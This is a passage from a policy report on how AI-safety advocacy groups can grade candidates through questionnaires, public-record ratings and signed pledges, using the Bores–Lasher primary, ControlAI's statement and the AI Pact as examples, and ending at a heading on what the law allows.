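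Spending is also a poor guide to the positions of candidates who don't receive it. Brad Carson runs Public First, the pro-regulation network that backed Bores. He told Newsday (2026) that Lasher was "very good on AI issues too" and added, "We win either way." A scorecard based on his group's spending would not have shown this. Most candidates receive no AI money. CNBC reported in July 2026 that Leading the Future, the industry's main super PAC, had backed 28 candidates, a small fraction of those running for Congress.

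Rivals will keep bringing up donors anyway, because voters appear to care. Guardrails Action, which wants strong AI regulation, surveyed likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio with the polling group Data for Progress. About three quarters said they would be less likely to support a candidate who received funding from AI companies' super PACs, according to Common Dreams' *Voters in Key States See AI Campaign Cash as More Politically Toxic*. A poll by an advocacy group calls for some caution, but this one helps explain why the debate turned so quickly to who was paying.

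Direct contributions are better evidence, since candidates can refuse them. End Citizens United's *Senate questionnaire* (2024) asks candidates whether they accept money from corporate PACs and lobbyists, but notes that refusing that money is not a condition of endorsement. An AI group could likewise list major donors beside the grade without counting them toward it.

### The AI questionnaires so far

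Questionnaires let raters compare rival candidates, provided that the candidates reply and the questions are specific. The Center for AI Policy ran a small pilot in 2024 and, as a result, endorsed Tom Kean Jr., a Republican House incumbent from New Jersey, and Caroline Gleich, a Senate candidate in Utah.

The Center for AI Policy quoted Kean's call for minimum cybersecurity rules for companies, including encryption and regular security audits. He was concerned about Chinese hackers stealing intellectual property. Supporting audits of a company's computer security doesn't imply supporting audits of what its AI models can do. Gleich said she would vigorously oversee AI development, which could mean anything from holding hearings to requiring licenses. Neither answer, as quoted, commits the candidate to a vote on frontier AI rules.

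The Center also praised Kean's legislative work, including on a bill to label AI-generated content, and Gleich's "enthusiasm". It therefore judged Kean partly on a record and Gleich on words alone. It did not say how many campaigns it had contacted, and two endorsements would mean much less if only two campaigns had replied than if fifty had.

Public First Action sent its 2026 questionnaire to candidates for the House, the Senate, governor and attorney general. Axios lists the topics as transparency, children, effects on workers, national security, whistleblower protections, and the balance between federal and state rules, but doesn't give the wording or report whether the group would publish the answers. If the answers stay private, the group can still use them to decide endorsements, but voters can't use them to choose a candidate, and nobody outside the group can hold the winner to them.

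Some questions also need different versions for the four offices. It makes sense to ask a Senate candidate whether they would vote for an audit bill. A candidate for attorney general could instead say whether they would defend the state's AI law if the federal government sued to block it.

The Center for Humane Technology's voter guide has five questions for candidates and lets voters grade the answers. The questions cover communities' say over AI, regulation in general, job losses, companies' accountability for harm, and children's use of chatbots. The Center defines a green answer as one in which the candidate understands the problem, offers workable solutions and puts the public interest first. In a yellow answer, the candidate is aware of the problem but has little grasp of solutions. In a red answer, the candidate dismisses the problem and may echo the industry.

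These definitions combine knowledge, policy and motive, so a candidate who understands catastrophic risk but thinks mandatory audits would make it worse doesn't fit any of the colors. A well-briefed candidate could get a green just for speaking fluently, and the Center for Humane Technology publishes a companion guide to help campaigns shape their positions, according to its *Voter Guide*. Voters can use the *Voter Guide* to start a conversation, but two voters could easily give the same answer different colors, so a group shouldn't collect their colors and publish them as ratings.

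### What silence means

Most candidates don't answer questionnaires. Vote Smart, a non-partisan organization that publishes information on American politicians, has run the longest series of tests. It asks candidates for their positions on a range of issues. According to its *About the Political Courage Test*, candidates pass if they answer and fail if they refuse.

In 1996, 72 percent of congressional candidates answered Vote Smart's questionnaire. By 2012 the rate was 23 percent, which Vote Smart (2012) called a record low. It was 24 percent in 2016, 26 percent in 2018 and 24 percent in 2020. The rate stayed low even though Vote Smart (2020) contacted candidates up to 14 times over ten months by phone, email and letter. Campaigns' most common excuse was fear of opposition research, specifically that rivals would use the answers in attack ads.

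Candidates with the most to lose seem to be the least willing to answer questions. A Vote Smart staff member told Public News Service (2007) that the campaigns that could raise the most money were generally the least likely to answer. Hillary Clinton, Barack Obama and Rudy Giuliani were all listed as non-responders that year. The political scientist Eric Herzik told the Nevada Appeal that minor-party candidates welcome any attention, while those with a realistic chance of winning mainly see risk. Similarly, in the 2026 Republican Senate primary in Texas, neither Senator John Cornyn nor Attorney General Ken Paxton answered The Texas Tribune despite repeated requests.

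Campaigns have another reason to keep quiet about AI. Bores told the New York journalists that House Democratic leaders had reportedly advised candidates in competitive districts not to talk about it, because doing so would attract spending against them. If that is right, some of the silent candidates privately favor strict rules.

A candidate's silence is weak evidence of their position. Suppose 40 of 100 candidates support mandatory audits and 60 oppose them. If 16 supporters and 8 opponents answer, the response rate is 24 percent, the same as Vote Smart's in 2020. Two thirds of the answers favor audits, though only 40 percent of all candidates do. Of the 76 candidates who didn't answer, 24 support audits, or 32 percent. Silence therefore lowers the chance that a candidate supports audits only from 40 to 32 percent, even though supporters were three times as likely to reply.

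Some replies are hardly more useful than no reply. In August 2026, Axios asked nearly 20 likely Democratic presidential contenders whether they supported Bernie Sanders's call for AI executives to "stop building machines that humans cannot control". About half didn't respond, and only one answered directly. Senator Chris Van Hollen talked about electricity bills. Senator Chris Murphy's office sent a link to an essay about his trip to Silicon Valley. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's chief of staff pointed to her bill on data centers and declined to comment on halting AI.

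The question was partly to blame. Hardly anyone wants machines that humans cannot control, but people disagree about which systems fit that description and who would decide. Sanders had not yet announced his bill, so a yes would not have committed a candidate to a specific policy. Even so, a scorecard should distinguish "no reply" from "declined to answer" and "replied without answering", because the last two show that the campaign saw the question.

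One way to treat a candidate who doesn't respond is to leave the rating blank. This accurately shows that the answer is missing, but it can discard good evidence. Governor Gavin Newsom, for example, didn't reply to Axios, but he had vetoed SB 1047, a major AI safety bill, and his rating should reflect that. Leaving ratings blank would also let candidates hide an unpopular record by not replying.

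A failing grade puts more pressure on campaigns, but it gives a candidate who ignored the form the same grade as one who opposes every safety rule. In the example above, that grade would be wrong for nearly a third of the silent candidates. The pressure doesn't seem to work very well, either. Vote Smart has publicly failed candidates and accused them of cowardice, and three quarters still don't answer. The response rate might have fallen even further without the penalty, but campaigns are clearly willing to accept it.

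Rating silent candidates from public evidence is the best of the three. Vote Smart's *2016 Congressional Political Courage Test Results* (2016) researched public records and published candidates' positions on thirteen key issues, whether or not they had answered. An AI group could give campaigns three weeks to reply, with two reminders. It could then draft an entry from votes, bills and dated statements and send it to the campaign a week before publication. The entry would state that the candidate did not answer. If the campaign responds with a new statement, the group can print it with its date as a late answer. If the search finds nothing specific, the right grade is "insufficient evidence".

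This takes far more work than sending a form. A small group should probably cover thirty competitive races properly instead of every race badly.

### What would have separated Bores and Lasher

The June 2026 Democratic primary in New York's 12th district, which Lasher won, is a good test of any rating method. A rating based only on the RAISE Act couldn't distinguish him from Bores, but their records differed in other ways.

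| | Alex Bores | Micah Lasher |
|---|---|---|
| RAISE Act | Wrote it | Cosponsored it |
| Everyday uses of AI | Often voted against Lasher's bills | Wrote bills on hiring, lending and health data |
| Data centers | Faster permits for those that pay for grid upgrades and run mostly on renewable energy | Supports a moratorium |
| Campaign platform | AI framework with 43 points | No AI section on the policy page |

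The second row comes from Dollars & Sense's *The AI Safety War in My Back Yard*, which relays a Politico report and whose author hosted a fundraiser for Lasher. Bores was often the only Democrat to vote against these bills, mostly on the grounds that they were too broad. But he supported some rules outside frontier AI. In 2026, he and a state senator got a bill on chatbot features that could harm children through both chambers, according to City & State (2026).

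Whether Lasher or Bores ranks higher depends on what the scorer means by AI regulation. In the debate, Lasher called himself the one candidate who had "voted consistently for regulation of artificial intelligence", as quoted in City & State's *AI and crypto take center stage at NY-12 debate* (2026). He would probably have scored higher than Bores on a scorecard that covered hiring, lending and data centers, but lower on one that was limited to frontier models and gave extra credit for authorship.

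On frontier safety, the record shows that the two men differed greatly in effort but not clearly in position. According to Tech Brew (2025), the legislature's version of the RAISE Act would have required large developers to publish safety plans and prohibited them from releasing models that posed a catastrophic risk. Bores told the New York journalists that the signed law was weaker than this version, and weaker still than his earlier drafts. It would have been useful to ask both men in a questionnaire whether they would try to pass the stricter version in Congress, and what they would give up for it.

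### Three questions that force a choice

Vague questions get answers that nearly everyone agrees with. The Jim Owles Liberal Democratic Club, a New York political club, opened its questionnaire by asking why the candidate was the best qualified to represent the district. In the club's *Candidate Answers to JOLDC*, Lasher replied that government is uniquely able to improve people's lives, a view that hardly any Democrat in Manhattan would dispute.

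A more specific question can still fail to separate candidates if the right answer is obvious. Consumer Watchdog Campaign's *CA Insurance Commissioner Candidates Respond to Questions on Insurance Access* (2026) describes a 2026 survey answered by seven candidates for California insurance commissioner. All seven agreed that insurers should have to cover homes that meet state fire-safety standards, so that question separated none of the 21 possible pairs of candidates. One candidate refused to rule out taking an insurance job within five years of leaving office, which separated six pairs. Three would not commit to some or all of the survey's climate measures, which separated twelve pairs when scored as one item.

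A good question therefore names an action and includes its main cost. These three are written for candidates for Congress.

| Vague version | Version that forces a choice |
|---|---|
| Do you support safe and responsible AI? | Would you vote to bar companies from releasing a frontier model until an outside auditor confirms that it meets federal safety limits, even if this delays American models by several months? |
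| How should federal and state governments share responsibility for AI? | A bill sets mandatory federal safety rules for frontier models and stops states from passing stricter ones. Leaders allow no amendments. Would you vote yes or no? |
| Will AI be a priority for you in Congress? | You can ask leaders to schedule only one of these bills in your first year. Which would you choose: audits of frontier models, limits on AI in hiring and lending, safety rules for children's chatbots, or a pause on new data centers? |

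Bores and Lasher might both have said yes to the audit question. That would still have helped a donor decide whether the race justified millions of dollars. Answers to the preemption question are harder to predict. Bores wants most regulation to be federal but would usually let states go further, so he would have had to decide which mattered more to him. The two would probably have answered the last question differently, since Bores built his campaign around frontier AI, while Lasher had put more of his own legislative work into everyday uses of AI.

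Herzik complained that forced-choice tests like Vote Smart's leave no room for nuance, and a candidate who can only tick a box has more to fear from an attack ad. Each question should allow "undecided" and an explanation of about a hundred words, which the group prints in full. The form should also state that the group will publish the answers. End Citizens United warns candidates only that it may release most of their answers. It also has them sign a statement that the answers are their own views, so they can't easily blame a junior staff member later. American charities face legal limits on how they word and publish such forms.

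Someone who opposes the group's aims should read the questions before they go out. If that person can't answer no to the audit question without sounding reckless, the wording is unfair, and the answers will mostly reflect how carefully candidates read it. An open question can still show what a candidate cares about. Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American elections, asks every candidate which areas of public policy they are passionate about. A candidate who brings up frontier AI there unprompted probably gives it more weight than one who mentions it only on an AI group's form.

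### Can promises and votes share a scale?

A scorecard that grades only the incumbent is of limited help to a voter choosing between an incumbent and a challenger. Rating both on one scale makes them easier to compare, but it tends to favor the challenger. Suppose an incumbent took the group's side on three of four votes, and a challenger gave the answer it wanted to all four questions. The incumbent would score 75 and the challenger 100, even though the incumbent's one bad vote may have been on a flawed compromise bill, which the challenger has never had to vote on.

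The group should send the challenger and the incumbent the same questionnaire and print their answers side by side. A separate column should list the incumbent's votes and anything the challenger did in another office, labeled with the name of that office. If the incumbent doesn't reply, voters can still see how the incumbent voted.

Over time, a group could measure how well answers to its questionnaire predict votes. If twenty new members had said yes to mandatory audits and fifteen of them later voted for an audit bill, a yes would suggest roughly a 75% chance of voting for such a bill. Twenty members are too few for a precise figure, and it might not hold for a harder vote or for a challenger whose party leaders oppose the bill. AI groups can't make even this rough estimate yet, because Congress has not held a close vote on frontier safety since they began sending out questionnaires.

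## Should a group ask candidates for a pledge, and what should it say?

A candidate who ticks "yes" to mandatory audits on a questionnaire can change her mind after the election, and few voters will notice. Groups ask candidates to sign public pledges so that they can tell voters about a broken promise, which makes a reversal more visible and politically damaging. The best-known American model is the Taxpayer Protection Pledge, which the activist Grover Norquist has used for decades to press Republicans to oppose tax increases.

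### How a signature can bind

Interest groups usually look for politicians who already agree with them, then reward or punish those politicians over many years. The political scientists Michael Tomz and Robert Van Houweling argue that pledges add pressure from voters. Even voters who disagree with the group will turn against a politician who breaks a promise to it, because they see the reversal as a sign of bad character.

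Tomz and Van Houweling tested this during the 2011 standoff over the US debt ceiling with survey experiments on Norquist's pledge. Respondents chose between anonymous senators, one of whom had signed the pledge and then supported higher taxes. That senator had good excuses, since the new taxes came with spending cuts and went toward reducing the deficit (*The American Prospect*, 2012). Even respondents who wanted the taxes called the senator dishonest and immoral, according to WBUR's *If You Take A 'Pledge,' Voters Say, Don't Take It Back* (2012). In a race between a Republican who had signed and a Democrat who had not, breaking the pledge would hurt the Republican unless about 98 percent of voters wanted higher taxes.

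A simplified model shows how large a penalty this implies. Suppose a share *s* of voters want higher taxes. Supporting the taxes raises the senator's standing with each of them by *k* and lowers it by *k* with everyone else. Breaking the pledge costs a further *c* with every voter. The reversal pays only if

*sk* − (1 − *s*)*k* − *c* > 0, which means *s* > ½ + *c*/(2*k*).

Without a pledge, *c* is zero and a bare majority is enough. A threshold of 98 percent implies that *c* is 0.96*k*, so the penalty for breaking the promise cancels almost everything the senator gains with a voter who agrees about taxes. But if only a quarter of voters hear about the broken promise, the average penalty drops to 0.24*k* and the threshold to 62 percent. Hardly any voters will know who signed a new pledge on AI audits, so the pledge will constrain signers only to the extent that the group can publicize a breach.

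The experiments probably overstate how much voters in real elections punish a broken pledge. The journalist Ezra Klein objected that respondents knew nothing about the senators except the pledge, while a well-known incumbent might survive breaking it. *Expanding retrospective voting to pledges* reports that earlier laboratory studies found that voters punish broken pledges, but studies of real elections, each limited to particular countries and a single economic pledge, found no such effect.

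In April 2012, the Senate voted on the "Buffett Rule," which would have set a minimum tax of 30 percent on millionaires. Of the 47 Republican senators, 41 had signed Norquist's pledge. Susan Collins, who had not, was the only Republican to vote for the bill, and WBUR attributes her freedom to do so to her refusal to sign. But none of the other five non-signers voted for it, so most of the Republican opposition probably had causes other than the pledge, although Tomz and Van Houweling argue that the pledge also discourages non-signers from raising taxes.

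The same reasoning applies to promises not to do something, such as a pledge against preemption. *Commitment and Consistency in Audience Costs Theory* argues that if the public punishes leaders for backing down from threats because it dislikes inconsistency, it should also punish them for breaking a promise to stay out of a conflict.

### How often do politicians keep signed promises?

There is little direct evidence on how often politicians keep promises they sign for advocacy groups. Research on other kinds of promises gives some idea of what makes a promise more likely to be kept.

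In Lang's experiment on campaign promises, participants broke fewer promises when others could see whether they had kept them, but they also made less generous promises. An AI group that checks whether signers keep their pledge should therefore expect candidates to ask for softer wording. Candidates also have another reason to be careful. *Asymmetric Accountability* reports two survey experiments, with 13,000 and 10,000 respondents, in which broken pledges often affected people's view of a government more than kept ones did.

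Strict wording may also help. Hicken, Leider and colleagues (2017) asked Filipino voters to promise not to sell their votes, which reduced vote-selling by 10.9 percentage points in the election with the smallest stakes. A promise to vote their conscience even if they took the money worked significantly less well. The strict promise had a larger effect where the payments were smaller. The study tested voters, not politicians, but a signed pledge could plausibly help a politician resist a lobbyist's phone call and still not be enough when party leaders threaten to take away a committee seat.

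Some promises fail because the politician can't control the outcome. *Promises Made, Promises Kept?* (Thomson and Schneider, 2026) gives the example of a British prime minister who vowed to cut net migration to the "tens of thousands", but EU free-movement rules and employers' demand for workers kept it above that level. A new member of Congress can promise how she will vote on audits, even though she can't guarantee that they will become law.

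A group that publishes how often signers keep their pledge should count only those who have faced a relevant vote. Suppose 30 candidates sign, 18 win, 12 of the winners face a relevant vote, and 9 of those vote as they pledged. The rate is 9 out of 12, or 75 percent. It leaves out the other 18 signers because 12 lost and 6 had no relevant vote. If 70 percent of similar members who didn't sign voted the same way, the pledge probably made little difference.

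### What a pledge can cost

A pledge limits what a signer can accept in a negotiation. The American Prospect compares a budget deal that breaks the tax pledge to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each legislator does better by acting selfishly even though all would gain from cooperating. A Republican who likes the deal would still prefer that colleagues pass it without his vote, because voting yes could draw a primary challenger. AI safety groups could create the same problem for their allies. Members who had promised to oppose all preemption would have to vote against a bill that requires the audits the group wants in exchange for blocking some state laws.

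But a limit can also help a negotiator. If Dana Ortiz, the invented House member, has promised to reject preemption unless the bill includes audits, she can tell her leaders that her voters would punish her for voting yes without them. This helps only if the leaders need her vote and the promise leaves room for a deal they could accept.

A pledge's wording can also commit candidates to the wrong policy. Senator Scott Wiener's office reports that the state legislators who wrote the first AI safety laws, including Wiener and Alex Bores, are now asking frontier developers to negotiate and agree on an independently verified pace of development. A pledge based on the disclosure rules those legislators passed in 2025 would not have mentioned pacing. Tomz and Van Houweling argue more broadly that pledges can produce unrepresentative policy by stopping politicians from following changes in public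 opinion.

*The Shift to Commitment Politics and Populism* (Bellodi, Morelli and colleagues, 2025) explains why voters may want pledges on AI. It contrasts politicians whom voters trust to adapt to events with politicians who promise specific policies that anyone can check. Distrustful voters prefer the checkable promises, especially on subjects where results are hard to judge, and the paper gives AI regulation as an example. In the paper's model, however, politicians tied to such promises also have reasons to weaken the courts and expert agencies that might obstruct those policies. This risk matters to AI safety groups because most of what they want depends on auditors and regulators who can use their judgment.

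Candidates who refuse to sign a pledge can look like opponents even when they share its goal. In the 2012 presidential race, Mitt Romney declined to sign an anti-abortion pledge that required support for specific strategies as well as the general aim. The Progressive Policy Institute, a center-left think tank, expected rivals to use the dispute to persuade conservatives not to trust him. Groups treat non-signers differently. No Fossil Fuel Money's *Candidates* page links to both a list of signers and a "Wall of Shame", while ACS CAN's list of responses to the Cancer Promise only marks a candidate as "has not yet responded". Representative Jay Obernolte, who later introduced the Frontier Act, has that label, but it doesn't show that he opposes cancer research.

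A signer risks almost nothing by making a promise that no one enforces. In 2026, President Trump persuaded technology companies, and later 23 Republican governors, to join a voluntary pledge to protect consumers from higher electricity bills caused by data centers. In OPB's *Trump says deal on data centers will lower electricity prices* (2026), an environmental campaigner said that the agreement had no means of enforcement and that ratepayers couldn't verify whether companies kept their word. Axios reports that many Republicans and some Democrats who had been close to AI companies are now trying to prove their "anti-AI bona fides". A vague pledge would let these politicians do so easily.

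A group needs many voters who promise to enforce its pledge. Sway's *No Data Centers* group asks voters to support only candidates who will stop data centers from being built in their communities. Its page showed 63 members and 180 recommended candidates, or almost three candidates per member.

A single pledge is unlikely to have all of these drawbacks, because some arise when a pledge is too binding and others when it isn't binding at all. A rigid, widely reported promise can lock its signers into a position, while a vague one that nobody remembers wastes time.

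### ControlAI's statement

ControlAI, the British group that helped draft the shutdown amendment NC12, has collected more signatures from politicians than any other AI campaign described here. The signers of its four-sentence statement note that leading scientists and AI executives want the world to treat extinction risk as a priority. They claim that specialized AI brings benefits while superintelligent AI "would compromise national and global security", and they urge the government to keep its promise of "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems".

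By May 5, 2026, sixteen months after the campaign began, 125 politicians had signed. lgonza and a co-author report that about three staff members worked on outreach to UK politicians, started with no contacts in Parliament and held more than 160 meetings. About 48.5 percent of the politicians they met who did not already support the campaign signed afterward.

That rate is high for such an unusual request, but it covers only people who agreed to a meeting, and they were probably more open to the argument than their colleagues. It also excludes those who signed without a meeting. There was no comparison group, so nobody knows how many would have signed after a good letter alone.

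The two writers compared the campaign with eight others and call it among the fastest they found in recent British political history. They disclose a conflict of interest, since some ControlAI staff founded the community the writers belong to and ControlAI could comment on their draft. Their figures for ControlAI come largely from the group itself, and they recommend giving it more money.

Their ranking also depends on who counts as a signer. Of the 125 signers, 32 sit in devolved legislatures, such as the Scottish Parliament. The other 93 are split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, so about 46 are MPs. The table uses the writers' figures to compare MPs only.

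| Campaign | What MPs did | MPs | Months | MPs per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | Signed the AI statement | About 46 | 16 | 2.9 |
| Zero Hour | Backed a climate and nature bill | 192 | 66 | 2.9 |
| People's Pledge | Backed a referendum on EU membership | 87 | 12 | 7.3 |
| The Big Ask | Signed a motion for a climate law | 412 | 42 | 9.8 |

ControlAI recruited MPs at the same average pace as Zero Hour and much more slowly than the People's Pledge and the Big Ask, which both had large advantages. The People's Pledge had a sympathetic press and 61 percent public support before it began, and the environmental group behind the Big Ask had at least 120 staff. ControlAI's result is still impressive for three people working on an unfamiliar subject, but "among the fastest" overstates how quickly it recruited MPs.

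The split also affects enforcement. Peers don't face voters, and members of devolved legislatures don't vote on UK-wide laws, so only about 46 of the 125 signers can both vote on a national AI bill and lose their seats for breaking their word.

The statement commits signers only to a belief and a general aim, so it would be hard for them to break. An MP who signed could vote against a licensing bill and explain that she wanted a different kind of binding regulation. The statement is more useful for finding allies than for holding them to anything. Labour's John McDonnell and the Conservative Desmond Swayne, both signers, were among the cosponsors of Alex Sobel's NC12.

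### The AI Pact

The AI Pact is closer to a conventional American pledge. Modern Action's *Candidates Are Signing a Pact Promising Action on Data Centers* (2026) reported on it on August 26, about ten weeks before the midterms. The pact comes from the Political Integrity Project, which grades candidates on financial transparency and anti-corruption commitments, according to NOTUS (2026). A progressive political action committee funds the pact. The pact's organizers consulted AI safety groups on the text but took no direct funding from them.

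Candidates who sign make five promises, including to advocate mandatory safety reviews for AI models, support an AI dividend for workers, and make sure consumers and companies can sue over harm caused by models. They also promise to back bans on tax breaks, secret deals and heavy energy use for data centers.

Daniel Lobo-Lewis, one of the founders, describes the text as a minimum, written so that candidates with strong ties to labor could accept it. Several unions want the construction jobs that data centers bring, so the pact doesn't demand a moratorium. This seems to have worked with Dan Osborn, a labor leader who ran for the Senate in Nebraska as an independent. Osborn said data centers can provide a lot of jobs, but also that a time-out "doesn't seem like a horrible thing".

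By late August more than 15 candidates had signed. Besides Osborn, they included Gina Hinojosa, the Democratic nominee for governor of Texas; Justin Pearson of Tennessee, who had fought pollution from SpaceX's data centers; and Will Lawrence, who had won a competitive House primary in Michigan. All except Osborn were Democrats. But Republicans were also campaigning on part of the same agenda. Axios' *Data center uproar scrambles the midterm election* (2026) reports that Chuck Gray won a Republican House primary in Wyoming in August after running ads that promised to "stop data centers".

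Bundling five promises probably kept some candidates from signing. If 80 percent of candidates accepted each promise, and their views on each were independent, only 33 percent would accept all five. Real opinions are correlated, so the loss would be smaller. But a Republican who wants safety reviews and dislikes the worker dividend can't sign only part of the pact. A group concerned only with frontier AI would do better to ask about reviews alone.

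The pledge's verbs are as vague as ControlAI's. A signer can "advocate" mandatory reviews in one speech and then vote for a bill that omits them. The promise on reviews would be much easier to check if it specified who conducts them and what happens to a model that fails.

The two candidates for governor of Texas signed different pledges. AP's *Trump expands a voluntary pledge to protect consumers from high utility bills* (2026) lists Governor Greg Abbott among the signers of Trump's electricity pledge, while Hinojosa had signed the AI Pact. A voter who heard only that each had "signed a pledge on AI and data centers" would not have learned how they differed.

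The November 3 results can't show whether signing the pact helped candidates. Some signers had built their campaigns on opposing data centers long before the pact existed, and they ran in places as different as Nebraska and Michigan. A better test would be to tell a random half of a sample of voters that a candidate had signed, then compare the two halves' support for that candidate.

### What a candidate can promise

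ControlAI's signers mostly stated a belief, and the AI Pact's signers mostly endorsed principles. Other promises are easier to check.

| Promise | Example | What would break it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | "Superintelligent AI could threaten human survival" | Publicly denying it | Requires no action |
| Principle | "I support binding rules for frontier AI" | Opposing every such rule | A signer can find fault with each bill |
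| Named bill | "I will vote for the Frontier Act" | A no vote | The bill may change or never reach a vote |
| Veto | "I will not vote for preemption without a federal standard" | A yes vote on a bill without one | "Federal standard" needs an exact definition |
| Procedure | "I will request a hearing on audits by June" | No written request by that date | A hearing may lead nowhere |
| Refusing money | "I will accept nothing from AI companies' PACs" | A donation in the public filings | Doesn't commit the signer to any policy |

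A pledge that names a bill is precise only while that bill is pending, and US bills expire at the end of each two-year Congress. Unless it passes first, the Frontier Act introduced in July 2026 will expire in January 2027, before any challenger elected in November can vote for it. Its sponsors can reintroduce it with different text, and signers would then disagree about what they had promised.

A veto promise avoids this problem, because a legislator can always vote no without waiting for leaders to schedule a friendly bill. It also suits the dispute over preemption, which matters most to safety groups and is more likely to come to a vote than a strict audit bill. But it does nothing to get audits passed, so a group that wants new rules needs to add a promise to act.

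Promises about procedure suit politicians who agree that a subject is urgent but disagree about the solution. Before the 2018 midterms, 107 Democratic House candidates signed a letter asking that campaign-finance and electoral reform be the next Congress's highest priority, according to HuffPost. Political Wire (2019) relayed that seven presidential candidates later took a similar "Reform First" pledge, and that the group behind it said it would raise money for all of them. The wording has to match the signer's office, since a committee chair can promise to hold a hearing on frontier AI audits but a new member can only promise to ask for one.

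A pledge to refuse industry money is easy for voters to understand, and many campaigns have tried it. End Citizens United claims that three quarters of top Democratic challengers took its pledge to refuse corporate PAC money in 2018. But in *The struggle of being a no-corporate-PAC-money Democrat* (González and Goba, 2026), House Democrats say the promise is easier to make than to keep. Candidates can also receive corporate PAC money indirectly. NOTUS found candidates in competitive races relying on money from Democratic leadership PACs, which members of Congress run to help colleagues, and many of those PACs receive significant donations from corporate PACs.

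A candidate can't refuse spending by an independent group. The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that American Mission, part of the AI industry's Leading the Future network, spent about $372,000 on an ad supporting Chris Gober, a House candidate in Texas. The ad did not explicitly mention AI. Under an American agreement called the People's Pledge, unrelated to the British referendum campaign of the same name, candidates who benefit from outside ads give campaign funds to charity. They give 50 percent of the ad's cost if a registered PAC paid for it, or 75 percent if a dark-money super PAC did (The American Prospect, 2026). An ad like Gober's would cost a signer about $186,000 or $279,000, depending on the type of group. Few pledges have such a clear penalty, but this one would punish a candidate for spending she may not have wanted.

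An AI group should keep a promise about money separate from one about policy. End Citizens United combines the two in its Unrig Washington campaign, where candidates refuse corporate PAC money and support a ban on stock trading by members of Congress. That makes sense for a group that focuses entirely on corruption. But some candidates will support AI audits and still want corporate PAC money, and a combined pledge would lose their votes on audits.

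### One pledge in three drafts

Suppose a group wants signatures from US House candidates in 2028 on preemption and audits. Its first draft is weak:

> I will fight for safe and responsible AI and support strong guardrails that put people first.

Nearly every candidate could sign a very general pledge, and no vote would clearly break it. Such a pledge also doesn't help voters tell rivals apart. On ACS CAN's list, both major-party candidates had signed the Cancer Promise in five of the races shown, including the Maryland and Wisconsin Senate races.

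The second draft is rigid:

> I will oppose any federal limit on state AI laws, under all circumstances, and vote for the Frontier Act as introduced in July 2026.

This is easy to check, but it forbids the trade that many safety groups would accept, and it names a bill that will probably no longer exist. The third draft is workable:

> If elected, I will keep two promises from January 3, 2029, to January 3, 2031. First, I will vote against any bill or amendment that blocks state safety laws on frontier AI, unless the same text requires independent safety audits and lets a federal agency stop the release of a model that fails one. Second, by June 30, 2029, I will introduce or cosponsor a bill that requires such audits. I may vote for a bill that funds the government or the military despite the first promise if I first vote to remove the clause that blocks state laws. If leaders allow no such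 vote, I will ask them for one in writing. If I change my mind, I will publish my reasons at least 14 days before the vote. "Frontier AI" means the models that California's Senate Bill 53 covers on the day I sign.

The table applies the three drafts to four things that Dana Ortiz might do after signing.

| What Ortiz does | Weak | Rigid | Workable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes for preemption with voluntary guidelines | Can't tell | Broken | Broken |
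| Votes for preemption with enforceable audits | Can't tell | Broken | Not broken |
| Votes for a defense bill with a preemption clause, after voting to remove the clause | Can't tell | Broken | Not broken |
| Never introduces or cosponsors an audit bill | Can't tell | Not broken | Broken |

The second row is the strongest argument against the rigid draft, because Ortiz would have to break her pledge to give the group what it wants. The last row shows another flaw in that draft, since she could do nothing for two years without breaking the pledge.

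A pledge should have an end date because the reasons for a promise can stop applying. The tax pledge, as reproduced in Nyhan's *The Americans for Tax Reform pledge protects special interests*, has no end date. In 2012, Senator Saxby Chambliss said he cared more about his country than about "a 20 year-old pledge", according to xpostfactoid. Voters also seem to dislike permanent promises. Blog for Arizona's *Is Grover Norquist losing his influence?* cites a Washington Post–ABC News poll in which 21 percent of registered voters preferred a presidential candidate who pledges never to raise taxes and 74 percent preferred one who doesn't. Two years is a sensible limit for an AI pledge, even for senators, who serve six-year terms. After that, the group can ask them to sign a new version.

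The exception for spending bills is deliberately narrow. Without it, leaders could attach preemption to the annual defense bill and make Ortiz choose between her pledge and soldiers' pay. With a looser exception, she could accept preemption in any large bill and blame the rest of its contents. She must therefore try to remove the clause first, which leaves a record that voters can check.

Signers who publicly withdraw from the pledge would probably still lose support, since respondents in Tomz and Van Houweling's experiments punished a senator for breaking a promise even when there were good reasons. The notice period gives voters time to object. It also lets the group distinguish a legislator who openly changes her mind from one who breaks the pledge and hopes nobody will notice, and the group should label them differently.

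Fixing the definition of frontier AI on the day of signing is a compromise. The definition may be out of date by the end of the term, but if it followed every later change to the California law, candidates would be promising to apply a definition they had never seen.

Before anyone signs, the group should name the people who will judge a breach. Three would be enough, with at least one from the signer's party and a majority from outside the group's staff. They would send the signer their finding, allow a week for a reply, and then publish the finding with the roll call number and one of four labels: kept, broken, withdrawn or not tested. A fixed date for the check also helps. A year after 27 technology companies signed an accord against deceptive AI election content, the Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) reviewed their progress. An AI group could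 publish its first check in July 2029, just after the deadline for the audit bill.

The group should show the draft privately to a dozen candidates from both parties before it launches. GZERO Media reported that no candidate had taken a 2023 pledge on the use of AI in campaigns, and an empty list of signers suggests that politicians see no reason to care. If several candidates object to the same phrase, the group can still change it.

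### When a questionnaire is better

A questionnaire is better than a pledge while a group is still working out what it wants. If its members disagree about whether to trade state laws for federal audits, a pledge would commit candidates to a position the group might abandon. A questionnaire is also better for comparing candidates, because it can show that one wants mandatory audits, another wants only disclosure, and a third hasn't decided. It also suits subjects on which no vote is likely during the next term, since nobody could check whether a candidate had kept a pledge. Charities have a further reason to use questionnaires, because American tax law limits their ability to ask candidates for pledges.

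A pledge is worth asking for when a specific vote is likely, the group can describe a bad vote in two sentences, and it has the money or members to tell voters about a breach. Preemption may already meet the first two conditions. Pauses, licensing and liability don't yet, because Congress is less likely to vote on them soon and safety groups disagree about the details.

Questionnaires and pledges also work well together. A group can send every candidate the same questionnaire, then invite those who said they would reject preemption without audits to sign a pledge on that point alone. Candidates who decline still have their answers on record, so the group need not count them as opponents. The group also learns which supportive candidates will sign, which may be the best available sign, before any vote, of who will keep their position under pressure from party leaders.

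## What does the law allow?

Whether a group may grade candidates or ask them for pledges depends mainly on its legal type. In the United States, a 501(c)(3) charity may not take sides in an election. A 501(c)(4) advocacy group may, as long as this isn't its main activity, and super PACs are formed to do so. Giving a challenger a letter grade is normal work for a 501(c)(4), but a charity that did it could lose its tax exemption.

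### What an American charity may publish

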